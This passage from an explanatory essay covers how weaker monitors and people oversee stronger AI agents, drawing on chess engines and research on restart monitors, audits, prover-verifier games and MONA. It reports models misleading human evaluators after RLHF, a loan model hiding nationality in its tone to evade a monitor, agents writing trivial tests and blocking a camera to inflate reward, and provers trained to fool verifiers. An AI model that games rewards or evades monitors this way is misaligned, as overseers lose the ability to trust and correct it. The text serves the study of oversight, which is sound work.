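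The strong agent's low failure rate only partly explains the loss from restarting. If its indicator had stayed as informative as the weak agent's, a drop in the indicator would mean a 30% chance of failure, and restarting would add 2 points. Restarting causes a loss instead because the strong agent's indicator is less correlated with success. But at a failure rate below about 2%, even the more informative indicator would do more harm than good, because too few of its alarms would be correct.

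Jain and Vedam, in their October 2026 paper on restart monitors, give a formula for this. Let $f$ be the share of runs that would fail if left alone, $h$ the share of those that set off the alarm, $a$ the share of succeeding runs that set it off falsely, and $s$ the chance that a restart succeeds. Then

$$\text{gain} = f\,h\,s - (1 - f)\,a\,(1 - s)$$

The first term covers runs that would have failed but succeed after a restart, and the second covers runs that would have succeeded but fail after one. The formula assumes that a restart returns to the original state, that its result doesn't depend on the abandoned attempt, and that monitoring adds no overhead.

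They argue that someone has to estimate the value of acting on an alarm, as well as predict failure. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and the alarm sounds in 90% of failing runs and 10% of succeeding ones. The alarm is correct in 90% of runs, regardless of how often restarts work. But restarting every flagged run lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if restarts never work, and raises it by 35 points if they work 80% of the time.

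Sometimes a monitor can't see enough to choose well between continuing a run and restarting it. Jain and Vedam compare two kinds of task that look identical until a certain moment, with no success so far. In one, the current run is about to succeed and a restart would fail. In the other, the current run will never succeed, but a restart would work 80% of the time. Any rule based only on what the monitor has seen risks losing at least 44 percentage points of success in one case or the other. A better indicator has to distinguish the two cases, but it can ignore details that wouldn't change the decision.

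### Restarting after a fixed number of steps

Jain and Vedam also studied 194 runs of coding agents on 19 problems from SymPy, the algebra library. A separate program ran hidden tests after every action, so they knew when each run first succeeded. They used these records to calculate what would have happened if someone had restarted every run that hadn't succeeded after a certain number of calls to the language model. They didn't build a monitor that read the agents' work.

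The first experiment gave two models five attempts at each of seven problems, with 30 calls per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 29 of 35 attempts and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 24. Luna usually succeeded early, while many of DeepSeek's successes came after call 16. Restarting at call 16, within the same total of 30, would have raised Luna's success rate from 82.9% to 85.1% and cut DeepSeek's from 68.6% to 26.3%. After 16 calls without success, a monitor therefore had reason to restart Luna but to let DeepSeek continue.

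Even Luna's small gain from restarting, 2.3 points, came from a single run. Six of its attempts were still going at call 16, and five of those were on a problem it never solved. The sixth was on a problem where four of five fresh attempts succeeded quickly. The gain didn't recur on 12 new problems. Luna finished seven of them by call 15 every time, so there was nothing to restart. On the other five, it succeeded once in 25 attempts, at call 23. Over all 19 problems, restarting lowered Luna's success rate by 0.2 points.

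The researchers then asked whether the records could justify restarting or continuing at particular moments on particular problems. They made 103 comparisons but had too little evidence to settle any of them. Their method is strict because it guards against even one error across a large set of comparisons. To show that a success rate was below 10%, it would need 90 failures in a row, or 42 if that were the only comparison. Few people who supervise an expensive task will have that many attempts at it.

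In another experiment, an intervention improved a visible sign without improving the outcome. On four hard problems, 18 of 20 runs ended because the agent had sent three invalid commands in a row. The researchers ran 20 more in which three invalid commands in a row instead started a new conversation and kept the agent's files. None of these runs ended because of invalid commands, but successes fell from one to zero and the average cost rose by 57%.

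### Alarms for weaker and stronger agents

Jain and Vedam discuss two recent systems that stop agents early, though they didn't test against either. One, *EET* (2026), uses records of earlier runs to decide when to end a new one. It ended about 11% of tasks early and cut costs by an average of 32%, while the share of problems solved fell by at most 0.2%. Saving money is a separate reason to stop a run, even when a restart has no chance of success.

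In the other study, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use a small language model as the monitor. It reads the problem and the agent's last eight steps, then estimates whether the run will fail. Jain and Vedam describe this study as the closest to their own work. Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained the monitor on runs of one agent, Qwen3.6-27B, and tested it on that agent and three others. They compared it with a rule that looks only at how long a run has lasted, since failing runs tend to be longer. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did something similar when they treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent starts "doing random things".

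The table shows the results when both methods could wrongly stop up to about a quarter of the successful runs.

| Agent | Tasks solved if left alone | Failures that run length caught | Failures that the trained monitor caught | Trained monitor's alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 57% | 72% | 76% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62% | 52% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67% | 51% | 68% | 59% |
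| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 33% | 45% | 47% |

The trained monitor caught nearly the same share of failures for both Qwen agents, but its alarms were right 76% of the time for the weaker agent and 59% for the stronger one. Almost all of that difference is because the stronger agent failed less often. Most objections to a very strong player's moves are false alarms for the same reason.

Run length was least informative for Gemini, where a monitor using it caught 33% of failures but also stopped about a quarter of successes. Skill alone can't explain this, because Qwen3.6-27B solved about as many tasks and the monitor caught 51% of its failures. The agents come from different companies and may fail in different ways. Success here means passing SWE-bench Verified's tests, which reject some correct work.

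Wang and colleagues then restarted flagged runs from scratch, this time using a monitor trained separately for each agent. Restarting raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen agent by 1.6 points and that of the stronger one by 0.2 points, which is one extra success in 500 runs. The stronger agent also gains less from a restart in the invented example, although in this study restarting did not lower its success rate.

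When the new attempt could see the code changes from the abandoned one and choose whether to use them, the weaker agent gained 3.8 points and the stronger one 5.2. The stronger agent seems to have been better at recognizing which of its earlier changes were worth keeping. When the monitor stopped one of the stronger agent's runs by mistake, the new attempt failed 8.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% after a restart from scratch. Saving the work therefore makes a false alarm much less harmful, which matters most for agents whose failures are hard to recognize. This approach also used 44% more computation than letting every run finish.

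### Interrupting an agent that was doing well

A monitor can also advise the agent and let it continue. Wang and colleagues tested an existing method in which Claude Sonnet 4 watches the agent and sends it feedback. This raised the weaker Qwen agent's success rate by 4.2 points and lowered the stronger one's by 3.2. They suggest that the messages disrupted reasoning that was already sound.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses with a monitor that was very good at predicting failure. Given one step from a failing run and one from a succeeding run, the monitor rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

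On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without the monitor and at most 38.5% with it. Another agent, GLM-4.7, did no better with the monitor, and a third, Qwen-3-8B, lost at least 2 points. All three did worse with the monitor on a second benchmark of more varied tasks, though it had only 30 tasks.

The monitor helped a little on simulated household chores, where the agents nearly always failed, so interruptions could disrupt few runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%, even though nobody had trained the monitor on such tasks.

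Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with two rates. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of failing runs that succeed once the monitor can intervene, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of succeeding runs that then fail. Intervening helps only if the agent's normal failure rate is higher than

$$\frac{d}{r + d}$$

In a trial on 50 of the household tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time, and it failed 89% of the time. The estimate of $d$ is rough because the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each round.

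For a restart, $r$ is the share of failures caught multiplied by the chance that a restart works, and $d$ is the share of false alarms multiplied by the chance that it doesn't. In the invented example, the threshold is about 8% for the weak agent and 13% for the strong one. The weak agent fails 20% of the time, which is well above its threshold, while the strong agent fails 5% of the time, which is well below its threshold.

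Better prediction wouldn't have helped much. A monitor with 23 times as many parameters predicted failure slightly less well, and the researchers calculated that even perfect predictions would have added only 4 to 8 points. The agents differed more in how well they coped with interruptions. MiniMax recovered after only 12% of interventions and GLM after 25%. Similarly, a developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

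### People who have to read the signs

A person supervising an agent has to find and interpret the signs without the thousands of labelled examples that a trained monitor learns from. Training the agent can also change what those signs mean. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models before and after they were trained to win human approval. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct.

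Training that rewarded evaluators' approval made the models' answers more convincing but no more correct. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems. After training, the models wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some programs were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators had written. The evaluators' usual signs of quality became less reliable because the training rewarded approval, not because the models became more skilled. The models were much weaker than today's, and people judged finished answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often supervisors of current agents make the same mistake.

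Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a tired supervisor may approve an agent's plan because it reads well. If developers count such approvals as successes and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which then receive even less scrutiny. This feedback loop is a hypothesis that they have not measured, but they suggest testing it by checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire.

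The explanation for why supervisors skim is better established. An agent produces reasoning, plans, commands and messages to other programs faster than a person can review them. The supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. Many systems ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Supervisors are then drawn to a count of passing tests or a short summary because it is the only part of the record they have time to read.

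Dhanorkar and colleagues describe several such shortcuts besides test results. Developers judged an agent's work by reading its plan, assuming it had followed the plan. One developer took agreement between two agents as a sign that both were right. Developers also tended to trust an agent when they knew too little to check it, for example when it used an unfamiliar library, even though they were then least able to tell a good sign from a misleading one. Asking for a correction could make the problem worse, because the agent might change other parts of the program and the developer would have to review everything again.

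Park and colleagues found that some developers planned more before the run started so that they would have less to supervise later. These developers listed what the agent should and should not do, and used disagreements between several agents to find gaps in the plan. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study also split work into small pieces that they could test separately, though this may not work for tasks that are hard to divide.

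How people interpret a sign also depends on what they expect. According to Gaube and colleagues, their judgement reflects earlier experience and how harmful they think a missed failure or an unnecessary intervention would be. A supervisor used to a weak agent may therefore keep treating a drop in test results as a serious warning after moving to a stronger one. Targets that reward quick approval instead encourage supervisors to overlook warnings, and people are bad at staying alert through long periods when nothing seems to need their attention.

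Gaube and colleagues recommend giving supervisors feedback on past outcomes, which could correct outdated expectations. But a supervisor who stops a flagged run never learns whether it would have succeeded, whereas researchers can let it continue and find out. Someone who stops every run with falling test results could keep trusting that sign long after it had stopped predicting failure. Supervisors could get this feedback by letting a few flagged runs finish when failure would do little harm.

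It is also hard to tell from supervisors' behaviour whether they are still supervising. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how often people disagree with an agent and whether they take longer over complex work, but warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start to game them. Fewer objections could also mean either that the supervisor is tired or that the agent has improved.

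### When the watcher is the stronger player

Intervening is much easier for someone who plays better than the system they are watching. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, measured how much a chess player gains from a strong helper who may choose only a few of the player's moves. Both players were equally strong, weakened versions of the engine Stockfish. The helper was Stockfish at its highest rating setting, 3190, which is stronger than any human.

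On each turn, the helper sampled moves the weaker player might make and estimated their average result. It did the same for its own moves and stepped in only if the difference was large enough. When it could intervene once per game, the best threshold was about a fifth of a win. When it could intervene several times, it did best with a lower threshold at first and a higher one for the last intervention.

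| Interventions allowed per game | Average score, random timing | Average score, chosen timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 66% |
| 2 | 53% | 76% |
| 3 | 55% | 84% |
| 4 | 57% | 91% |

Without help, the player scored 51%, slightly more than half because it had the first move. One well-timed intervention helped more than five made at random moments, which raised the score only to 58.5%. Three well-timed interventions helped about as much as a 285-point rating advantage. The helper also rarely missed a good moment to intervene. In a version with one intervention, letting it choose in hindsight between acting at once and waiting for the next opportunity raised the score by less than 2 percentage points.

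The helper's moves were excellent in both columns, so most of the benefit came from knowing when they were needed. To know that, the helper had to estimate what would happen if it stepped in and if it didn't, the two quantities that Jain and Vedam say a restart monitor must compare. A club player watching Stockfish at full strength can't estimate either one well.

Keren tested only games between engines. In his comparison with human games, people wasted good positions more often than engines did, by about 8 percentage points on average. He therefore expects a human player to gain less from the same help.

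## Tested ways to keep progress measurable

Full-strength Stockfish could pick the right moment to step in for a weaker player, but a monitor weaker than the system can't do the same. Such a monitor can look for better evidence, or developers can change the system to make its progress easier to assess. Better evidence doesn't affect the system's performance, but it may arrive late or be impossible for the monitor to check. Changing the system usually reduces its performance somewhat.

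### Auditing finished work

An audit compares the indicator with the outcome on runs that have already ended. It comes too late to correct those runs, but it shows how reliably a given reading predicts the outcome for the current system. Gaube and colleagues treat correcting individual cases and evaluating the system as separate jobs. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient is doing real-time oversight, while a developer who tracks the tool's accuracy over many patients and eventually retrains it is doing systemic oversight.

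Suppose a team audits 60 runs of a coding agent that passed every visible test, and 15 of them fail a held-out check. The best estimate of the failure rate is 25%, but the sample is small. For $n$ audited runs with a failure share of $\hat p$, Wilson's formula gives a range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

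With $z = 1.96$, for 95% confidence, the range is about 16% to 37%. If the team audits 240 runs and 60 fail, the range narrows to between 20% and 31%, so auditing four times as many runs roughly halves the width of the range. Some doubt remains even when an audit finds no bad runs, because if one run in 20 were bad, an audit of 60 runs would still find none about 5% of the time.

Detecting a change in a rate takes more audits than estimating the rate. If 25% of an old model's fully passing runs are bad and 15% of a new model's are, the team needs to audit about 250 of each model's fully passing runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team that changes models every few months may not finish the audits before the result is out of date.

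The team also has to audit low-scoring runs to see whether they fail the held-out check more often. It should choose runs at random, because auditing only the suspicious ones would make the agent look worse than it is.

A held-out check loses its value once people use its results to choose between programs. Suppose 20 programs would each pass 80% of all possible cases, and the held-out set contains 50 tests. Chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/50}$, or 5.7 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 90% on average. A developer who keeps that program gains nothing, because it would score about 80% on new tests.

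Held-out tests become even less useful if the developer also repairs the failures they reveal. The agent is then working towards the held-out tests as well as the visible ones, so SpecBench's comparison between the two suites would no longer be very informative. A team can avoid this by using some tests to choose programs and others only to audit them, and by replacing the audit tests once they have influenced a decision. This requires a steady supply of new tests that neither the agent nor its developers have learned from.

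### A stronger evaluator's estimate

Chess broadcasts often show an evaluation bar beside the board that shows which side a chess engine rates as better. As long as the engine is right, a viewer who knows only the rules can see from the bar when a player who is a rook down is winning, even though the material count suggests otherwise.

The position itself remains just as hard to understand. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) points out that an engine's evaluation shows which move it rates highest but not the ideas behind that choice. *Tracking vs. Deciding* (Li and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a player rated 1500 who asks Stockfish why a move was wrong. The engine's answer may begin with a quiet rook move whose purpose becomes clear only twelve moves later. Such a player can trust or ignore the evaluation bar but can't check it. AlphaGo's engineers had a similar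 problem in the fourth game against Lee Sedol, when the program's estimate stayed high for eight moves after its mistake.

The person's contribution is also easy to overestimate. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes augmentation, where a person does better with a machine's help, from synergy, where the pair also does better than the machine alone. Suppose a human monitor correctly identifies failing runs 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time with an evaluator's help, while the evaluator alone is right 85% of the time. The help raises the monitor's accuracy by 20 points, but the pair is still 5 points less accurate than the evaluator alone. Detecting this requires testing the monitor alone, the evaluator alone and the two together.

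The most capable AI systems may have no stronger evaluator. Developers can use a second copy or a similarly trained model, but it may have the same blind spots. People may still help by comparing evaluators. The same review cites Garry Kasparov's account of freestyle chess, in which players could consult engines, and skilful use of several engines could make up for weaker chess ability. A monitor who can't judge a position can still look more closely when two evaluators disagree about it. Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence, particularly if they learned from the same data.

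### Teaching people the machine's concepts

People would depend less on a chess engine's evaluation bar if they could learn to judge positions as the engine does. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether they could in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), working with four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to plans in its play. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and could be taught to another AI program through examples. Then they picked positions that illustrated each pattern and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

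Each grandmaster first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles, with four per concept at every stage.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
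| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and each of them improved. But the study had no comparison group that solved the later puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the gain could have come because those puzzles were easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and some players mentioned that move in their notes but chose another.

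One grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the area around Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. In one line of AlphaZero's analysis, this weakness later allowed a queen sacrifice.

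Another concept involved playing for space and active pieces with less material than the opponent. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one, because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues concluded that the grandmaster probably hadn't learned the concept. A monitor would especially need to recognize this kind of compensation, because it makes a material count misleading.

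The study measured whether players could find a move, not whether they could tell who was winning, so it doesn't show that the training would make them better monitors, although it makes this plausible. The teaching also took a lot of the players' time and covered only three or four concepts per player, and a newer engine might need new lessons.

Concepts that are easy to read may be too simple to help. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (2026) describes a program that produced readable tactics. Most of the tactics suggested moves closer to those of an engine imitating weak players than random moves were, but all of them did worse than random when compared with the choices of the engine Stockfish. The researchers concluded that the tactics resembled a beginner's play.

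*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tests more directly whether an explanation is useful. Its method describes what becomes true after one move but not after an alternative, and scores the explanation by how well its ideas separate good positions from bad ones. A high score doesn't mean that the engine reasoned in the same way, but it may be enough for a monitor, which only needs an indicator that predicts success.

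### Rewarding visible progress a little

Developers can also give the system a small reward for making its progress visible. KataGo's reward for points and Leela's bonus for shorter wins both work this way. The reward should decide between options that are about equally likely to succeed, but be too small to make the system choose one that is much less likely to.

If the reward includes the true outcome, a simple calculation limits the cost. Let $P$ be the chance of success and $I$ the indicator, scaled from 0 to 1, and suppose the system maximizes $P + cI$. If it prefers plan A to plan B, then

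$$P_B - P_A \leq c\,(I_A - I_B) \leq c$$

With $c = 0.02$, the system never gives up more than 2 percentage points of success to look better. When researchers varied the objective of SAI, a Go program, it gave up about that much or less for far larger margins on the small board.

The calculation doesn't guarantee that the indicator will be informative. In Go, the rules determine who owns each point, so a program can't fake territory at the end of a game. A coding agent, however, can make tests pass without building working software. If developers reward the agent for passing tests because they can't measure the true outcome, the reward doesn't include $P$ and nothing limits the loss. A small bonus is therefore more useful in settings like games, where the outcome is easy to measure, than in those where it is hard to measure and monitors most need help.

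### Training for answers that a weaker checker can verify

A more ambitious approach is to train the system to produce work that someone less capable can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by showing why this might be necessary. They trained a language model on school-level maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

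The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, the prover trains against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats. Ideally, the verifier would accept all the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject every wrong one, however cleverly written.

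After several rounds, the helpful prover was much more accurate than at the start, and people could check its solutions as well as they could check the original model's. Nobody had trained it on human judgements of readability, so training it to write for a small model had also helped people. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

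Training worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computation. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspected that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They said other training settings might have worked better.

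Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by training two models. They trained the first, the solver, only to get correct answers, and the second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller model could check them, while keeping the solver's answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. The model trained with their version of the original game was right only 22.3% of the time, but it had to write a checkable solution without any private reasoning beforehand. Kim and Lee note that this may explain much of the difference.

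The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee therefore lowered the translator's reward when it made a wrong answer look unusually convincing. The translations became shorter and better structured, but the researchers didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

### Reading a model's reasoning as it works

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this trace during the run. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied 84,396 traces from 12 open models on maths, science and logic problems. They cut off each correct trace at different points and asked a small model to finish the problem. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy across the cut-offs, so a trace scores highly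 if each part of it helps the small model.

More accurate models tended to produce less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. The correlation is weaker, about −0.17, when calculated using only the 12 models' overall ranks. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth for accuracy and third for transfer utility, so greater skill doesn't have to make a trace harder to follow.

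The researchers also had small models judge whether traces were correct. In maths, the small models raised fewer false alarms on traces with higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.90 when a larger model had planted the errors, and they also caught more of the errors. In logic puzzles, they raised fewer false alarms but were no better at finding errors. In science, the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the length of the trace. Science questions often depend on facts that a small model doesn't know and can't check from the trace, even when the argument is clear.

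These are correlations, so they don't show that training for transfer utility would make errors easier to catch. The researchers tested only other models as readers. Existing training probably won't improve transfer utility by accident, since two common reward models scored correct traces almost no higher when they were more useful to weak readers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training that rewards only correct final answers.

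Another option is to convert the trace into a form a program can check. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary written reasoning into explicit steps and claims, checks some of them automatically and others with a language model, and reports where an error occurred. The system improved results on contest maths, planning and logic problems, but required extra computation.

A trace that passes every check can still be a poor guide to what the model is doing. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a trace need not describe the computation that produced the answer. This matters more for an agent halfway through a task, where the monitor uses the trace to predict what the agent will do next, than for a maths problem, where a valid argument is enough to establish the result.

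### Rewarding only steps the overseer can foresee

An agent may take several steps that each look harmless but together inflate its score. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that removes the incentive for such plans even if nobody can recognize them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action at step $i$ for everything that follows from it. MONA counts only the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

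$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j \geq i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $a$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must give this approval without seeing how the plan turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

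In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, regardless of how much they covered. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but the model's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the reward for passing tests to the reward for writing them, so trivial tests earn 1.9 in total and thorough tests earn 1.5. MONA leaves the later reward out when it scores the tests, so both kinds earn 0.9 and the model has no reason to make its own tests easier.

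As expected, the ordinary model learned to write trivial tests and poor code, and its measured score rose. The MONA model had a lower measured score but did better on held-out tests, so a monitor who compared only the measured scores would have chosen the worse model.

In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided whether to approve them from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

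The overseer has to base its approval on foresight. When the researchers instead based approval on what happened after a separate, fixed model completed the loan decision, the hidden signals returned. They expect a similar problem if an overseer relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve a trick it doesn't understand.

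*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined how much the quality of approval matters. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid game, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking the camera that watches it.

| Training method | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
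| MONA with approval from a trained model | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original experiments, which used about a million training steps. Heath's best run with a trained overseer used 1,536 steps, so its low success rate may mainly reflect too little training. The run still shows that a system can stop cheating without becoming useful, so a low rate of reward hacking isn't enough to judge a remedy.

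Training with MONA also means losing good plans that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like an error at first. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a Go program trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. This would be a pure loss in Go, because the rules define success exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a surprising plan could be either brilliant or a way to exploit the reward, and losing both kinds may be worthwhile.

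MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the test answers, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, since they thought better monitoring was enough for those.

### Chess engines built for weaker partners

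Chess can be used to measure how well a weaker player can follow a stronger one. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) formed teams of one strong engine and one weak one. The weak engine was Maia, which imitates human players, here at a rating of about 1100. Before each move, a coin toss decided which of the two would play it, and they couldn't consult each other. The strong engine therefore had to leave positions that its partner could handle.

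The researchers' best engine for this game accounted for each other player's likely moves over the next two half-moves. Its team scored 66.5% against a team led by a small version of Leela. In ordinary chess, without partners, the same engine scored only 14% against Leela.

The engine's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of win probability per move compared with 1.16. But its partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Part of that 0.84-point difference came from setting traps for the opposing team's weak player, so clearer play doesn't account for all of it.

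The engine's results also depended on whether it had been trained for its partner. With models of 23 individual human players, its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of them. The researchers also used a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia but played in a different style. Engines trained for Maia lost when paired with this Stockfish, and those trained for this Stockfish lost when paired with Maia. The researchers didn't test their engines with people.

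People at different levels also need different help. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a method for choosing when an engine should help a chess player. For weaker players, the moments it chose were strongly associated with a vulnerable enemy king, perhaps because these players had trouble finishing an attack. The association didn't appear for stronger players.

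The study by Hamade and colleagues suggests a practical test of whether a system's work is readable, which is to interrupt the system, give the unfinished work to someone less capable, and see how well they complete it. Roytburg and colleagues did much the same with reasoning traces. A software team could stop an agent halfway through a project and ask a developer to finish it. Failure would show that the developer couldn't take over if necessary, but it wouldn't prove that the agent was taking the wrong approach.

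### Pressure on the new indicator

The new indicators these remedies provide, including verifiers, may fail just as the old ones did if developers train or select systems to do well on them. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a review of how developers train models to reason, points out that rule-based checkers can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and that superficial features can sway language models acting as judges.

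Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers by training new provers to fool them. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round of training. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Larger verifiers and more rounds made cheating harder, but a longer attack might still have worked.

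One method is to keep the indicator out of training. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. An agent that loses reward whenever a scanner finds malicious code may learn to disguise the code rather than stop writing it.

Their loan experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. They think it was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. The reward for accurate loan decisions was therefore enough to produce hidden signals, and removing the monitor from training wouldn't have prevented them, though it would have given the model one less reason to hide nationality.

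It is also hard to keep an indicator completely separate from model development. Developers who see a model do badly in an audit will probably change the model or choose another, so the audit influences which models they keep even if they never train on its results directly. This effect is much weaker than that of training on every result, but it builds up over many decisions.

Several signs of progress are harder to fake than one. If two checks each miss 20% of bad runs and their errors are independent, only 4% of bad runs pass both. But if 10% of bad runs pass every check for the same reason, and the remaining errors are independent, about 11% pass both, even though each check still misses 20%. Adding more checks of the same kind can't bring this below 10%. More checks also produce more false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 10% of good runs and these errors are independent, a monitor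 who responds to either one will interrupt 19% of good runs.

The prover-verifier experiments suggest that it is hard to make a human check independent of a model's. The method is promising because solutions that were more readable to models were also more readable to people. But as the sneaky prover learned to fool the small model, its wrong solutions seemed to become harder for people to catch, although this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. A person who reads a solution after the verifier has approved it may therefore miss the same errors.

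Signs that measure different things can also conflict. In the study of reasoning traces, no model ranked in the top three on all five measures of legibility, and short traces with little repetition often helped weak readers less. Averaging the measures into one score would hide these conflicts and give developers a single new target. A monitor can learn more by keeping the measures separate and investigating when they conflict.

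Developers can also limit how many future steps an agent's training takes into account. Farquhar and colleagues varied this horizon in the grid game. With a short horizon and reliable approval, the agent did the task as intended. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. But when approval was unreliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. The safe range of horizons therefore depended on how good the overseer's judgement was.

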